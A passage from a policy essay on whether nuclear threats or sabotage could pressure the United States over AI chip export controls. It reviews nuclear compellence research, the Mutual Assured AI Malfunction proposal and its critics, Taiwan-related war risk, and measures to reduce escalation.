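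This reasoning would weaken if Chinese leaders thought an American laboratory was about to gain a permanent lead, because they would then face a deadline. But the AI project's progress would set that deadline, so they would have more reason to attack the project than to demand chips.

### Sechser and Fuhrmann's data

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons help states make this kind of demand. Their data set covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened military force. Because some demands were joint, the episodes yield 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

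Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for non-nuclear challengers. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. The data therefore show no detectable effect of nuclear weapons on a challenger's success, either harmful or helpful.

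They give three reasons: nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing things, using them would turn much of the world against the user, and the coercer's own survival is rarely at stake. An official who said that an AI gap threatened the state's existence would be trying to overcome the third problem, but he would have to convince Washington as well as his own government.

None of the failed threats by nuclear-armed states in the data set was aimed at ending sanctions or export controls. In two fairly close cases, Britain demanded in 1956 that Egypt open the Suez Canal, and Israel, which the data set counts as nuclear-armed, demanded in 1967 that Egypt reopen the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli shipping. Egypt refused both times, and Britain and Israel went to war with conventional weapons.

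### Kroenig's contrary findings

Matthew Kroenig (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He studied 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In a later version of the analysis, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, states with larger arsenals were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. Kroenig reasons that a state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a higher risk of one.

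In a blog debate about the two studies, Kroenig (2013) also attacked Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. Hardly anything in the data predicted success, and in some of their statistical models, military weakness appeared to help. He took this as a sign that the data were miscoded.

He and two colleagues then reanalyzed the same data in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). They accepted that threats by nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states. But they found that nuclear-armed states made far more threats, about one for every 1,000 opportunities compared with one for every 16,000, and so had more successes. Since 1945, nuclear-armed states had tried 49 times to compel a state with fewer nuclear weapons or none, but had never tried to compel a state with more.

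The difference in attempts may have other causes, since countries that build nuclear weapons tend to be powerful or to have serious enemies. Kyle Beardsley makes a related criticism of Sechser and Fuhrmann in Trager, Beardsley and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-15* (2020), arguing that if ambitious or endangered states are the ones that build the weapons, comparing them with other states reveals little about what the weapons do. Higgins et al. found in *Survivability Not Superiority* that Kroenig's result did not hold up under other reasonable choices about coding and modeling.

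Both sides' statistics count crises or demands involving nuclear-armed states, whether or not anyone made a nuclear threat. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten demands since 1945 that came with an open or tacit threat of nuclear use. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis. That is more than a confirmed sceptic would expect, but ten cases are too few to establish a precise success rate.

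The disagreement matters less for chip controls than it may seem. China has hundreds of warheads and the United States has thousands, so Beijing has no more reason to expect a threat to work under Kroenig's theory than under Sechser and Fuhrmann's. North Korea is in an even weaker position. Russia would be better placed under Kroenig's theory because its arsenal roughly matches the American one, but it would still lack a clear advantage.

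Downes and Glaser's conditions for nuclear compellence are also discouraging for China. They expect it when a state cares more than its target does, can't get its way with conventional forces, feels free to break the norm against nuclear use and has the nuclear advantage. China could not use conventional forces to make American companies sell it chips, but Washington also regards its AI lead as vital, and China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A nuclear threat over chips would certainly surprise Washington, and surprise sometimes helps, as it did against Japan in 1945. But Downes and Glaser expect surprise to work when the state making the threat can do much more nuclear damage than its target, and China does not have that advantage over the United States.

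### Raising the risk instead of threatening a strike

Kroenig's best reply is that nuclear strategists have known about the credibility problem since 1960. Instead of threatening a deliberate strike, a leader can put forces on alert and frighten the other side with the risk of an accident.

If China put its missiles on alert until Washington lifted its chip controls, and each month carried a 1 percent chance of accidental nuclear war, the accumulated risk after a year would be about 11 percent. American officials might well decide that the controls weren't worth that risk. But Chinese leaders would be running the same risk, and they could end it at any time by standing their forces down. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that leaders rarely take such gambles because they prefer to stay in control.

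In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) study the records of four crises, including the Cuban missile crisis, and find that the leaders making the decisions experienced nuclear superiority as irrelevant or as a source of dangerous pressure. They quote President John F. Kennedy's advice that nuclear powers should avoid confrontations that leave an adversary to choose between "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". A nuclear ultimatum over chip controls would leave Washington with that choice.

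Some danger would remain. Dan Reiter, another reviewer in the roundtable, compares nuclear coercion to a fire axe behind glass, useful only in narrow and dire circumstances. A government that sincerely believed its survival was at stake might resort to nuclear coercion, but it would first have less drastic ways to deal with a rival's AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

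A state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger its rivals even if it could control the AI, and would endanger everyone if it couldn't. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project, and they could do so because large data centers are hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still sabotage it.

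Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
2. Saboteurs secretly steal models, degrade training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centers or their power plants, or delete code.
4. Armed forces physically attack data centers or their power plants.
5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centers or threats against things unrelated to AI.

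A state could make a nuclear threat at the fifth level, but it would have passed four milder options first. Hendrycks and colleagues think even physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

Threats of sabotage suit a state that is falling behind much better than a nuclear ultimatum does. The state can start small and deny involvement, and sabotage slows the rival even if the rival concedes nothing. But sabotage would narrow the gap only by holding back the leader, and it would not get China any chips.

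Unlike Washington, Hendrycks and colleagues want export controls mainly to keep AI chips away from terrorists and "small pariah states". Sellers would need licenses naming each buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be, and the chips could calculate their location from signal delays and shut down if someone moved them. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop smuggling to China, and they reject the view that companies should sell chips to anyone who can pay.

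They predict that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", but the American controls exist partly to put China at such a disadvantage. If the prediction is right, more effective controls are more likely to provoke sabotage.

### The critics and the replies

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney were among the first to object. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to them and several other critics, arguing that automated AI research could turn those months into a decisive lead.

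David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that fully automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning lines if the faster forecasts were right. An earlier line is safer, but an attack would be harder to justify because the project might never have become dangerous.

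Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state might as well continue its AI program, since at worst sabotage would cause it to lose the same program it would give up by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection, and they doubt that any state would press on against such a response. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it is a weaker claim than the comparison with mutual assured destruction suggests, because a nuclear aggressor expects to lose far more than the attack itself.

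Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states can't reliably see how far their rivals have got. Hendrycks and colleagues had written that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. CSIS is much less sure, suggesting that China could hide large computing sites among aluminum smelters or near big dams, where heavy power use looks normal, and that the United States might discover major Chinese advances one to two years late. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right, but a strategy that relies on states acting on what they see depends more on good visibility than other strategies do.

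In the same article, Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They were replying to Rehman's complaint that threats of sabotage are coercive, and they present sabotage as self-defense. The legal claim is weak, because training a model isn't armed force under the UN Charter. But a Chinese or Russian official could now quote two American researchers calling the pursuit of AI dominance an act of war, a label neither government is known to have used about AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

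The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited Abecassis and Hendrycks et al. as holding different views. It also cited a RAND working paper on the risks of preventive attack.

### Do tight controls make war more likely?

The argument that chip controls make war more likely rests mainly on Taiwan. People used to speak of the island's "silicon shield", the idea that China would not attack a place whose chips it needed. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls are weakening this shield, because China now gets few of Taiwan's best chips and has less to lose. They also worry about timing. Xi has told his army to be ready to invade by 2027, the Chinese Communist Party holds its congress late that year, and the United States and Taiwan both elect presidents in 2028. AI companies forecast human-level systems in the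 same few years.

They also give reasons to doubt such a threat. China's economy is fragile, corruption scandals have shaken its army, and Beijing may think talk of human-level AI is overblown. The 1941 oil embargo on Japan suggests that a cutoff can hasten war, but Japan was already conquering its neighbors.

The opposing argument is that giving in to threats brings more of them. Schelling recalls that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, saw no vital American interest in Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese coast that Taiwan held, but said that leaving it under duress would do the United States too much harm. Abandoning one commitment makes others harder to believe, and Russia and North Korea would notice if a nuclear threat got chip controls lifted. Beardsley adds that states tend to ask for more when their bargaining position improves. CSIS's forecast that China will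 eventually run short of chips for the largest models gives Washington another reason to keep the controls, because lifting them early would give up most of their value.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Refusing to yield is a sensible response to open nuclear threats, which are the kind most likely to be bluffs. But refusing to yield would not stop a government that says little, concludes that it is losing and moves against Taiwan or American data centers. Washington can therefore ignore threats over its controls and still ask whether a particular control is worth the added risk. China has traded rare earths for a concession, which shows that it can bargain over the controls without nuclear threats.

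### Lowering the risk while keeping the controls

Several proposals would leave the chip controls in place. Hendrycks and colleagues want the major powers to discuss the escalation ladder openly, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a wider war. They would also put the largest data centers far from cities, which requires no treaty. Another of their suggestions is inspections in which an AI system examines a site's code and reports only whether the site is building a forbidden kind of model. Inspections would require a great deal of trust, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the AI version speculative.

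Schelling's point about assurances also applies to Washington, because a state under pressure has little reason to change its behavior if the pressure will continue anyway. American officials could say which uses of chips they are trying to prevent and which sales they would allow indefinitely. Chips that report their location would make that promise easier to keep, since Washington could allow civilian sales with less fear that the chips would end up in a military laboratory. But China might refuse to buy hardware that an American company could switch off.

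The fear that AI could disarm a nuclear state also depends on American nuclear policy. Preble and Ruiz, whose main argument does not address chips, want Washington to settle for a force that can survive an attack and retaliate. They think that adding warheads and building the "Golden Dome" missile defense signals offensive intent. A Chinese general worried about losing the ability to retaliate would have more immediate reason to fear Golden Dome's interceptors than a shortage of Nvidia chips, and Washington could limit the interceptors without changing its export rules.
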